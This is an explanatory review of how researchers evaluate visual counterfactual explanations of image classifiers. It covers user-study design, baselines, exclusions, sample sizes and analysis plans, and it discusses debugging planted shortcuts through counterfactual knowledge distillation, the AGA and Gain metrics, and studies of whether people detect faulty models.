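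This task requires the researchers to know the answer, which they rarely do for an ordinary network. Mertes and colleagues also asked people to describe the network's reasoning and gave them points for mentioning cloudy areas in the lungs. The counterfactual group again did best. But the training labels were based on cloudiness, so the marking scheme assumed that the network looked for it. If the network had learned a shortcut instead, a participant who discovered it would have scored nothing.

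Several image studies test whether counterfactuals teach people about what the images show, rather than about the model. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), Goyal and colleagues taught 26 graduate students to tell pairs of bird species apart. When students chose the wrong species, some saw which regions of the two birds made the difference, others saw a heatmap, and the rest learned only that they were wrong. *SCOUT* (2020) and *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) changed the design so that learners could not use cues outside the regions the explanation selected. In a 2026 study of medical training, *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, participants look at a real X-ray and choose between two generated images of the same patient with other conditions.

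Experiments that test whether counterfactuals help students identify species are useful to teachers, but students who score well may have learned little about the model. Suppose a network recognises a bird species by the branch it usually sits on. A faithful counterfactual would change the branch, and the student would learn nothing about the bird. An unfaithful one that changed the beak could lead to a better test score.

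### A model with a known answer

For *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues created synthetic images so they would know what participants should find. Their image generator, Two4Two, draws two abstract animals made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards along its body, while Stretchy has that pair moved outwards. Leg position ranges from 0 to 1, and between 0.48 and 0.52 the two animals are equally likely, so leg position does not reveal the label there.

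This overlap made a colour shortcut useful to the network, because Stretchies within it were more likely to be red and Peekies to be blue. The researchers also biased the shape of the blocks, which were mostly cubic in clear examples of Peeky and mostly round in clear examples of Stretchy. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the label.

A network may not learn every bias in its data, so Sixt and colleagues measured what their network had learned. They made pairs of images that differed in only one attribute and compared the network's outputs. They recorded how often the prediction flipped and how much of the change in output a linear fit to the attribute could explain ($R^2$).

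| Attribute | Predictions flipped | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.006 |

In the study, the correct answers were that leg position, colour and block shape are relevant, and that background and bending are not. Block shape and bending had similar flip rates, but changes in shape tended to push the output in a consistent direction, while bending pushed it either way at random.

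The line between relevant and irrelevant attributes is open to question, because changing the background occasionally flips a prediction. A participant who called the background relevant would lose a mark for a partly correct answer. Researchers who use this task should tell participants what counts as relevant, and choose irrelevant attributes that affect predictions as little as possible.

### The comparison

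Comparing an explanation method with a baseline is informative only if the baseline could plausibly do better. The simplest way to learn about a classifier is to look at some images and its outputs, so Sixt and colleagues used this as their baseline. They arranged 50 images in five columns, sorted by the network's output from "very certain" of one animal to "very certain" of the other.

The counterfactual group saw a grid of the same size, in which each row showed one animal gradually changing. The model being explained was an invertible network, so it could produce these images itself. The generative method that Hvilshøj and colleagues tested uses the same type of network. Another group saw concept explanations, which highlight regions in several images that activate the same internal pattern. Every group saw the same number of images, so no group could do better by seeing more of them.

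A baseline can also work so well that no other method could do better. Sixt and colleagues checked for this in a preliminary study, with 43 people in the final analysis. With the grid alone, 86 per cent correctly judged leg position to be relevant, but only 49 per cent did so for colour, which left room for improvement.

The main studies with visual counterfactuals differ widely in what they compared:

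| Study | People analysed | Task | Comparison | Result for counterfactuals and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 26 | Distinguish bird species | Heatmaps; no explanation | 78.8% against 74.3% and 71.1% |
| Mertes and colleagues | 118 | Predict a diagnosis | Two kinds of heatmap | Better by about 1.5 standard deviations |
| Huber and colleagues | 81 | Identify the key object | Same screens, no counterfactuals | 1.65 against 0.80 points out of 3 |
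| Sixt and colleagues | 192 | Identify relevant attributes | Sorted grid; concepts | 84.5% against 80.8% and 32.2% |

Sixt and colleagues' grid was the strongest baseline, because it contained enough information to find every bias. Huber and colleagues predicted that their control group would beat the older method CSE, but it scored clearly lower, 0.80 points against 1.18. However, the control group saw fewer images than the others, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra images. Goyal and colleagues' heatmaps were a strong baseline, since they also pointed learners to parts of the bird.

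Mertes and colleagues had no group without explanations, so it is unclear whether the counterfactuals helped or the heatmaps did harm. The heatmaps were also at a disadvantage, because they showed which areas the network relied on, while the diagnosis depended on how cloudy those areas were. In the survey of radiology residents, the condition without an explanation could hardly have done best, because the question was about how the system had reached its verdict. In 30 responses, residents objected that they had no information about this.

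A bad explanation can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared useful heatmaps with no explanation and with an uninformative heatmap, which marked whatever stood out in the image regardless of the classifier. People who saw the uninformative heatmap were worse at predicting the classifier than people who saw no explanation. This kind of placebo helps control for the possibility that any explanation might make people pay more attention. But if it is the only comparison, a useless method could look helpful because the placebo lowered people's performance.

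None of the counterfactuals in the table came from a diffusion model. Some of Huber and colleagues' participants complained about artefacts. Newer generators might avoid these, but a cleaner image can still contain irrelevant changes. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, a method paper from September 2026, leaves for future work a test of whether clinicians find its images useful for auditing models.

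### The participants

Participants should resemble the people who will use the explanations, or the task should make prior knowledge irrelevant. Sixt and colleagues made it irrelevant by inventing animals that anyone could learn to recognise within minutes. Mertes and colleagues wanted to help people without medical training, so they exaggerated the relevant changes in their counterfactuals. They warn that experts might prefer subtler changes.

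Participants' background can change the result. In Goyal and colleagues' main study, all the students worked on machine learning. In a small follow-up, nine people with no knowledge of the field scored 61.7 per cent without explanations and 72.4 per cent with counterfactuals. They gained more than the students did, but nine people are too few to establish a difference.

Experts are hard to recruit, so some studies ask a few of them to judge many images. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists assessed 240 predictions, each explained once with a counterfactual and once with traditional heatmap-style methods. More images give a better estimate of how these two radiologists respond, but not of how much other radiologists would differ.

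Online participants may rush or misunderstand the task. Sixt and colleagues recruited people with academic degrees, showed them three tutorial videos, tested their comprehension and paid a bonus of 40 pence for each correct answer. They automatically excluded and replaced 145 people who had failed a test twice, skipped a video, run out of time or withdrawn consent. After 240 people had completed the study, two annotators read their written justifications and excluded another 48 for copied answers or serious misunderstandings. This left 192 of the 385 people, about half, in the analysis.

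The later exclusions were uneven. The researchers removed 9 of the 80 people in the grid group, 18 in the counterfactual group and 21 in the concept group. If counterfactuals are harder to understand, removing the people they confused makes the method look better than it is. Huber and colleagues removed nobody from the control group but 7 of the 30 people who saw counterfactuals from their own method. One of their grounds for removal, never looking at the counterfactuals, could not apply to the control group.

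Some exclusions are unavoidable, but the criteria should work the same way for every group. A comprehension test given before group assignment meets this condition, but a test of the explanation itself does not, because the explanation partly determines who fails. Researchers should report exclusions by group and repeat the analysis with everyone who finished the study.

### The outcome

The main outcome should be the number of correct answers about the model. Sixt and colleagues also reported accuracy for each attribute, which revealed effects that the overall score had hidden:

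| Attribute | Counterfactuals | Sorted grid | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Background | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Block shape | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Posture | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| Overall | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals and the grid did not differ significantly overall (P = 0.441). Counterfactuals helped people identify leg position and colour, but made them more likely to believe that the background mattered. People given concept explanations did worse than chance. More than 80 per cent of them called the background relevant, and about two-thirds called the animal's colour irrelevant.

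The participants' written answers help explain the results. Many people who saw the grid looked for a rule without exceptions, so when they saw animals of both kinds in blue, they concluded that colour could not matter. The counterfactuals changed the animal's colour while keeping much else the same, which may have made a tendency easier to notice.

The same presentation made small errors misleading. The counterfactuals slightly altered the background, and 21 people noticed. Twelve concluded that the background was relevant, while nine thought the change was too subtle to matter. Sixt and colleagues measured the change by training a separate network to read the attributes from an image. Across a row of counterfactuals, leg position changed by 0.66 on average and animal colour by 0.44, but background colour by only 0.045, on scales from about 0 to 1. A change of less than 5 per cent of the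 range was enough to mislead some people. Even a method with good sparsity scores could have this problem, since the participants knew only that something had changed.

Satisfaction ratings can't replace these measurements. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) showed this with an app that predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula based on five features, including weight and units of alcohol. In the training phase, 127 participants predicted the app's answers for 40 people and received feedback after each prediction. The counterfactual group read, for example, that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. The causal group read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted the app's answers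 for 40 new cases without feedback or explanations. Half of the cases were over the limit, so guessing would be right about half the time.

The table shows average accuracy across both phases. The satisfaction and trust scores are sums of questionnaire answers, and higher is better.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
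| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, but not significantly more accurate than the causal group. Its satisfaction and trust were significantly higher than the causal group's, but not the control group's. A researcher who used only the questionnaires would have missed the one clear difference in understanding, and might have mistaken the large difference in satisfaction for a difference in understanding. The causal group even gave lower ratings than the control group, though it had made slightly more correct predictions.

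Other studies also found that people's satisfaction or trust didn't match their understanding. Huber and colleagues' counterfactuals improved people's understanding of the Pacman programs but not their satisfaction. In Mertes and colleagues' study, people who saw LIME heatmaps trusted the network about as much as those who saw counterfactuals, but were much worse at predicting its output. Satisfaction is still worth measuring because people may refuse to use an explanation they dislike, but it needs to be reported separately from understanding.

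The two radiologists also rated their confidence that each of the network's predictions was correct. An explanation that raises this confidence is helpful when the prediction is right but dangerous when it is wrong, so researchers should report the two cases separately. Mertes and colleagues did a similar check on people's confidence in their own predictions of what the network would do, and found that counterfactuals increased confidence only in predictions that were correct.

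Decisions about using a model depend on other knowledge and judgement as well as an understanding of the model. In Sixt and colleagues' pilot studies, people considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Huber and colleagues asked participants which Pacman program should play for them to score more points or survive longer. The counterfactuals did not improve these choices, perhaps because people also needed to know which strategies work well in Pacman. Neither result shows that the participants misunderstood the models.

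### The sample size

The sample size depends on the smallest difference that the study needs to detect. For a question with a right answer, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the expected shares of correct answers in two groups. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

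Sixt and colleagues' colour result gives a worked example. With 59.2 per cent correct for the grid and 82.3 per cent for counterfactuals, the square bracket is 0.387 and the squared difference is 0.0534, so $n$ is about 57. Smaller differences need many more people. A study that tests five attributes also needs a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, such as 1 per cent for each test:

| Correct answers in the two groups | People per group, 5% level | People per group, 1% level |
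|---|---|---|
| 59.2% and 82.3% | 57 | 85 |
| 80% and 90% | 196 | 292 |
| 80% and 85% | 903 | 1,343 |

Researchers planning a new study should not assume the full 23-point difference in colour, because it was the largest of the five differences and chance probably exaggerated it. They should also recruit extra people to allow for exclusions. Sixt and colleagues excluded a fifth of the participants who completed their study, and at that rate researchers need to recruit 71 people per group to end up with 57.

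Many studies are too small to detect the effects they test for. Detecting Goyal and colleagues' difference between 71.1 and 78.8 per cent would take about 500 independent answers per condition. Their students gave about 800 answers across three conditions, and answers from the same student are not independent. The difference was significant only at an 87 per cent confidence level, below the usual 95, and the difference from heatmaps only at 51 per cent. Delaney and colleagues describe an extreme case in which Akula and colleagues divided 20 experts among ten conditions, so each result came from two people who saw five test images each.

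The formula covers a single yes-or-no question. For more complicated outcomes, researchers can simulate the planned study using earlier data. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *For Better or Worse*, did this for their game about feeding aliens and found that 40 people per group would give more than 85 per cent power for a medium-sized effect. Without earlier data, researchers usually assume an effect size. Huber and colleagues assumed a difference of 0.7 standard deviations and calculated that they needed 28 people per group, but after uneven exclusions the most important group had only 23.

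### The analysis plan

Before collecting data, researchers should choose the main outcome, the exclusion criteria and the statistical tests, and publish the plan. Sixt and colleagues preregistered their two main tests, comparing counterfactuals with the grid and concepts with the grid. They did not preregister the tests for individual attributes. After they corrected the p-values for eight tests, three differences between counterfactuals and the grid remained significant: leg position (P < 0.001), colour (P = 0.033) and background (P = 0.033). The results for colour and background are good reasons for a further study, but they are weaker evidence than preregistered tests with the same p-values would be.

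The plan should also say what the researchers will conclude if they find no significant difference. Sixt and colleagues' result does not show that counterfactuals and the grid are equally good. If each person's five answers were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall difference would run from about 2 points in favour of the grid to about 9 points in favour of counterfactuals. Reliably detecting the observed difference of 3.7 points would take about 300 people per group. To claim that two methods are equivalent, researchers have to state in advance the largest difference they would ignore, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit in both directions.

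Tests should normally be two-sided, because explanations can do harm. Huber and colleagues predicted that their counterfactuals would make people more satisfied than no counterfactuals, and they used one-sided tests. The p-value was 0.996, and they reported that satisfaction had not increased. But a one-sided test in the opposite direction would have given a p-value of about 0.004, so the counterfactuals probably made people *less* satisfied.

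The analysis also has to treat people as the independent units. The survey of 12 radiology residents collected 72 ratings for each type of explanation, and the main test treated them as if they came from 72 different people. But someone who gives one high rating is likely to give others. Ignoring this can make a difference look more certain than it is, or hide a consistent difference within each person. The images matter too, because a result from six X-rays may depend on which six the researchers chose. A mixed-effects model can account for both the person and the image.

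Many research groups could afford a study like this. Sixt and colleagues spent about £5,000, including pilot studies and software, and published their images, videos and questionnaires for others to reuse. They estimate that repeating both studies would cost £2,500 and comparing one new explanation with the grid would cost £1,400. The £1,400 is presumably for 80 people per group, as in their own study. Detecting a difference between 80 and 90 per cent would take about 245 recruits per group, allowing for exclusions, and cost roughly £4,300 at the same rate.

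## Testing whether counterfactuals help to debug a model

A debugging test measures whether counterfactuals help remove a shortcut from a classifier. Researchers usually plant the shortcut themselves, for example by training the face classifier on photographs in which nearly all the blond people are women. After using the counterfactuals to correct the classifier, they test it on images where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as photographs of blond men.

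### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

The main procedure of this kind is counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe in detail. It has five steps:

1. Take a training image with its correct label and choose another class as the target.
2. Generate a counterfactual that the classifier puts in the target class.
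3. Show both images to a teacher, who may be a person or a program. The teacher decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed.
4. If it has not, add the counterfactual to the training data with the *original* label.
5. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged dataset, and repeat the process if necessary.

Suppose the original image shows a blond woman, and the counterfactual gives her a man's features but leaves her hair blond. The classifier now predicts "non-blond". The teacher sees that the hair is still blond, so the image is added to the training data with the label "blond". Repeating this adds many blond men to the data, so sex predicts the label less well. The procedure can work even if the original data contained no blond men, whereas methods that give more weight to rare groups would have nothing to reweight.

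If the hair has darkened, the counterfactual has changed the right feature. The text of the 2025 paper describes adding such images with the target label, but its pseudocode leaves them out. The October 2026 benchmark by Bender, Kunz and colleagues also discards them. Anyone reporting a repair experiment should state whether they added or discarded these images.

Most of the experiments use an "oracle" as the teacher, a second network trained on data without the shortcut. Bender, Delzer and colleagues also tried three other teachers on the images of small squares. One was a person who accepted or rejected image pairs, another was a program that checked whether the edit fell mainly within the relevant region, and the third answered at random. The oracle worked best, but the person and the program also improved the classifier. The random teacher reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance,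 so the improvement depends on the judgements and not just on having more images.

Deciding when to stop retraining is also hard, because the validation images usually contain the same shortcut as the training images. If the shortcut matches the label in 98 per cent of 200 validation images, only four images contradict it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that this scarcity makes choosing between models or settings unreliable. CFKD instead uses "feedback accuracy", the share of validation counterfactuals in which the teacher finds that the right feature changed. This measure does not need the rare images, but it depends on the explainer as well as the classifier. For example, a generator that tends to darken hair whatever feature the classifier uses would raise the score even if the classifier had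 not been repaired.

### Average group accuracy and Gain

Ordinary accuracy can hide the fault. If the shortcut matches the label in 98 per cent of the test images, a classifier that uses nothing else is right 98 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore divide the test images into groups by class and shortcut. For the face classifier, the four groups are blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men. Average group accuracy (AGA) is the mean of the accuracies in the groups, regardless of their size:

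$$\text{AGA}(f) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{G \in \mathcal{G}} \text{Acc}_G(f)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups. The classifier that uses only the shortcut gets everything right in two groups and everything wrong in the other two, so its AGA is 50 per cent.

Gain is the share of the remaining error that the correction removes:

$$\text{Gain} = \frac{\text{AGA}_{\text{after}} - \text{AGA}_{\text{before}}}{100 - \text{AGA}_{\text{before}}} \times 100$$

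In one test, Bender, Kunz and colleagues corrected a classifier that distinguished crocodiles from lizards partly by their surroundings. Its AGA rose from 57 to 64 per cent. The correction recovered 7 of the 43 points missing from a perfect score, so the Gain was 7/43, or 16.3 per cent.

Dividing by the remaining error makes it easier to compare classifiers with different starting accuracies, but it also magnifies small changes in classifiers that are already accurate. A rise from 98 to 99 per cent is a Gain of 50 per cent, and it may come from a few images. A paper should therefore report AGA before and after the correction, along with each group's accuracy and number of images.

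### Repair results

Bender, Delzer and colleagues corrected classifiers for five tasks, using SCE to generate the counterfactuals. In the smiling task, the shortcut was a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. The follicle task came from toxicity testing, in which researchers count different types of follicle in rats' ovaries. Growing follicles tend to be larger, so the classifier had learned to judge by size instead of by the layers of cells that define the type. The table shows AGA in per cent and the Gain calculated from it.

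| Task | Before | After CFKD | Best other method | Gain from CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small squares | 51.1 | 94.5 | 78.6 | 88.8 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 58.1 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 79.1 | 77.5 | 23.4 |
| Tumour tissue | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 52.3 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 52.8 |

Most of the competing methods need labels that show which training images contain the shortcut. For example, one retrains the classifier's last layer on a small balanced set, and another penalises the classifier for responding to the shortcut. Bender, Delzer and colleagues point out that giving these methods perfect labels put CFKD at a disadvantage. But CFKD also had an advantage, because its teacher had learned from data without the planted shortcut, and such data are often unavailable.

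In another comparison of correction methods, this time with scarce data and strong shortcuts, Delzer and Bender found CFKD the most consistently effective. Bender also developed CFKD, so a replication by an independent group would be stronger evidence.

The October 2026 benchmark compared explainers using the same correction procedure. Each explainer had a budget of 800 training and 200 validation counterfactuals and one round of retraining, with an oracle as the teacher. The table shows the Gain in per cent, with the standard deviation where there were four runs.

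| Explainer | Small squares | Blond hair | Tumour tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 5.0 ± 13.8 | 12.5 ± 22.2 |
| DiME | 69.1 ± 3.5 | 16.0 | −3.9 |
| ACE | 38.8 ± 38.8 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| FastDiME | 66.3 ± 7.4 | 13.1 ± 3.2 | 15.3 ± 3.1 |
| SCE | 90.6 ± 1.0 | 23.4 | 22.2 |
| DiDAE | 77.0 ± 2.2 | 35.5 ± 2.3 | 35.0 ± 10.0 |

SCE was clearly best on the squares. DiDAE led on the faces, although SCE had flipped far more predictions there. DiDAE's lead on the tissue images is less certain, because its results varied widely and SCE had only one run. ACE's result on the squares is what two runs near 78 and two at zero would produce, so its average doesn't describe a typical run.

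The same explainers also have very different Gains on the small squares in three papers by overlapping groups of researchers. The first column below comes from the paper in which Bender and colleagues introduced SCE. The second is calculated from the AGA that Bender, Delzer and colleagues report.

| Explainer | SCE paper, 2025 | CFKD paper, 2025 | Benchmark, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.8 |
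| DiME | 9.3 | 0.0 | 69.1 |
| FastDiME | −3.3 | 75.7 | 66.3 |
| SCE | 93.4 | 88.8 | 90.6 |

SCE was consistently good, but DiME looked almost useless in two papers and fairly good in the third. The papers do not explain the difference. Gains from separate studies are therefore not comparable, even when the dataset has the same name.

Gain also depends on the classifier and the teacher. When Bender, Kunz and colleagues used DiDAE to correct a simple classifier built on a large pretrained network, the Gain on blond hair was 70.6 per cent, compared with 32.7 per cent for the ordinary network in the same run. They also tried a less laborious form of teaching, in which they viewed edits of one kind in a collage and gave a single verdict on all of them. This worked as well as the oracle on the squares (80.1 against 79.2 per cent), but on the faces the Gain fell to 20.9 per cent, because they had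 to accept or reject each set of edits as a whole and the sets of face edits were less cleanly separated.

### A shortcut that nobody planted

Bender, Kunz and colleagues also looked for an unknown shortcut in a classifier they had trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars. DiDAE can edit an image along any of 6,144 directions, each meant to represent one visual concept. The researchers selected the directions that seemed to affect the classifier and edited photographs along each one. They then counted the edits that flipped the prediction, including only those where a further check confirmed that the intended concept had changed.

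The top-ranked direction altered the body of the car, which is a legitimate cue. Rail tracks came second, with 40 confirmed flips, and graffiti third. Earlier research had reported graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding. The track direction represented a view straight down a receding track. Some of the edited images contained no car, but the classifier still labelled them "freight car".

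The paper's first author acted as the teacher and marked the tracks as irrelevant. One round of correction raised AGA from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent, a Gain of 21.6 per cent. The evidence that the classifier relied on the tracks is more convincing than the evidence that the correction helped. Before the correction, the classifier had misclassified one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Each group counts for a quarter of the average, so the improvement of 0.8 points is smaller than the effect of getting one more of those images right, which would add 0.9 points for a freight car or 1.5 for a passenger car.

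A companion test provides better evidence that the repair works. The researchers trained a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats only on images in which fireboats were spraying water and lifeboats were not, so they knew in advance which shortcut to look for. The water jet came first in the ranking. After correction, accuracy rose from 93.4 to 98.1 per cent on images without a jet, but only from 98.8 to 99.3 per cent on images with one. Accuracy improved most where the shortcut had done the most harm, as expected if the correction removed it.

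### What a Gain proves

A positive Gain shows that the correction procedure used the counterfactuals to improve that classifier. Bender, Kunz and colleagues consider Gain immune to adversarial changes, because the retrained classifier learns nothing from them. The final measurement also uses real images, so attractive generated images alone cannot raise Gain.

But a method can achieve a high Gain with few good explanations. On the small squares, DiME achieved a Gain of 69 per cent even though its counterfactuals also changed the second classifier's prediction for only 8 per cent of the original images. Bender, Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that a few reasonable images may be enough on a simple dataset, and they call Gain "coarse and teacher-dependent".

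A Gain also does not prove that the counterfactuals are faithful. A generator could turn every woman into a man and every man into a woman, whatever classifier it is supposed to explain. If the classifier relies on sex, many of these images would flip its prediction, the teacher would label them correctly, and retraining would reduce its reliance on sex. The images would be useful training data, but they would reveal nothing specific about the classifier.

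Some of the improvement may be unrelated to the shortcut. Bender, Delzer and colleagues found that CFKD improved classifiers even when they had planted no correlation. They conclude that the teacher must have passed on knowledge about other, unknown shortcuts. A simpler possibility is that any classifier trained on only 1,000 images benefits from extra images labelled by a better classifier.

Two control experiments would help to separate these explanations. The first would correct the faulty classifier with counterfactuals made for a sound one. If the Gain were just as large, it would not depend on the counterfactuals explaining the faulty classifier. In the second, the oracle would label the same number of generated images that are not counterfactuals, which would show how much of the Gain comes from the oracle alone.

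A Gain achieved with an oracle also does not show that a person would have noticed the fault, because the oracle only has to recognise blond hair. Even a human teacher could label hundreds of images correctly, and so help to repair the classifier, without realising that it relied on sex.

### Whether people find the fault

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could find a fault in a program that plays the video game Space Invaders. The study used two trained programs, a normal one and one that could not see its own ship. Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning watched a video of each program and tried to identify the faulty one. They then studied 20 game screens with counterfactuals, ten for each program, and tried again.

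Half the participants saw generated counterfactuals, and the other half saw the most similar real screens on which the program chose a different move. The table shows how many of the 30 people in each group identified the faulty program.

| Type of counterfactual | After the videos | After the counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 17 | 27 |
| Real screens | 19 | 14 |

None of the people in the first group correctly named the fault after watching the videos, but 60 per cent did after seeing the generated counterfactuals. These never moved the ship, because its position made no difference to the faulty program. The real screens often differed from the originals in many ways, and sometimes the ship had moved too. Realism was therefore less useful than leaving irrelevant details unchanged. Huber and colleagues found the same pattern in their own images, where neither of the two generators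 they compared moved the ship for a faulty program, even when asked for the opposite move, but both sometimes did for a normal one.

This is good evidence that counterfactuals can help people locate a fault, but the task was easier than real debugging. Participants knew that exactly one of the two programs was faulty, and they chose the fault from a list of four objects. They also saw the changes highlighted and had a chart summarising their earlier answers. Someone auditing a single image classifier has no sound model to compare it with and no list of possible faults.

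In *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024), people liked counterfactual explanations of a driving program's crashes but did not benefit from them. The program drove on a simulated motorway, and each counterfactual was a series of actions that would have avoided the crash, such as slowing down or changing lane earlier. A comparison group was told which action had been responsible but not what the program should have done instead. Sixty people studied ten crashes with explanations and then diagnosed nine new ones without them.

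| Outcome | Counterfactuals | Responsible action only |
|---|---|---|
| Found an action to change | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Found a way to avoid the crash | 17.03% | 18.5% |

With 30 people in each group, the first difference is one answer out of 270. Yet people rated the counterfactuals as significantly more useful, detailed and actionable, and felt significantly more confident that they understood the program. Confidence without better performance is a risk in debugging, because a confident developer may stop looking for bugs.

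The study had no group without explanations, so both kinds of explanation may have helped equally or not at all. If all the answers were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in how often participants found the action would run from about 8 points in favour of the simpler explanation to about 9 points in favour of counterfactuals, so a modest benefit is still possible. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that the task was hard because people had to reason about a chain of events, whereas a counterfactual image shows a single change. Participants were correcting the program's actions in one situation, not repairing the program.

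### Counting false alarms

Research on other kinds of explanation shows why a debugging study should include models without a fault. In earlier experiments, some explanations could reveal a shortcut, but the people checking already knew what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly et al., 2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut when people don't know what to look for.

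They planted three shortcuts in images: a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned a shortcut, they added it to images that the model had not assigned to the linked class, and measured how often the prediction changed to that class. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10 per cent of the time for every shortcut and class.

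In a user study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw heatmaps, some saw how much the model depended on named concepts, some saw the training images that had most influenced it, and a control group saw only its predictions. The table shows the median ratings from people who had received no warning about possible shortcuts.

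| Explanation | Normal model | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

All three explanations lowered the median rating of the faulty models from 4 to 3, but the influential training images made people equally doubtful about a normal model. In a study of only faulty models, all three would have looked equally helpful. A rating of 3 is neutral, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that even with the other two explanations, people did not clearly reject the faulty models. When people received a warning, only those who saw named concepts rejected the faulty models, with a median rating of 2.

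Explanations can wrongly suggest that a model relies on a tag. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps often highlighted a tag even when the model ignored it. Counterfactuals could mislead in the same way if the generator tends to remove tags while changing something else. Before recruiting participants, an evaluator can measure this by taking images that contain the tag, generating counterfactuals for a model that ignores it, and counting how often the tag disappears.

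A study of visual counterfactuals could combine these methods as follows:

1. Train several faulty and several sound classifiers with the same architecture and similar ordinary accuracy. Use more than one shortcut, including one that is hard to see, such as a blurred background. Check what each classifier has learned by adding and removing the shortcut.
2. Generate counterfactuals for all the classifiers from the same originals, with the same settings, and choose the examples at random.
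3. Give each participant one classifier at a time, without saying how many are faulty or what the fault might be. A comparison group sees the same number of ordinary images with the classifier's predictions.
4. Ask whether the classifier relies on something irrelevant and, if so, what. Pay equally for recognising a fault and for recognising a sound classifier.
5. Report the share of faulty classifiers for which people named the right fault, and the share of sound classifiers in which they reported a fault that was not there.

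Suppose that people using method A report a fault in 80 per cent of faulty classifiers and 60 per cent of sound ones, while people using method B report one in 60 per cent of faulty classifiers and 10 per cent of sound ones. A study that tested only faulty classifiers would rank A higher. But if only ten of the 100 classifiers that a company checks are faulty, A produces 62 warnings, of which 8 are correct, and B produces 15, of which 6 are correct. A finds two more faults than B but raises 45 more false alarms.

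The participants' judgements can also serve as the teacher's answers in CFKD, so that the Gain is based on what people noticed. The researchers should run the same correction on the sound classifiers. If a participant mistakes a legitimate feature for a shortcut, retraining will teach the classifier to ignore it, and the loss of accuracy shows how much harm a false alarm can do.
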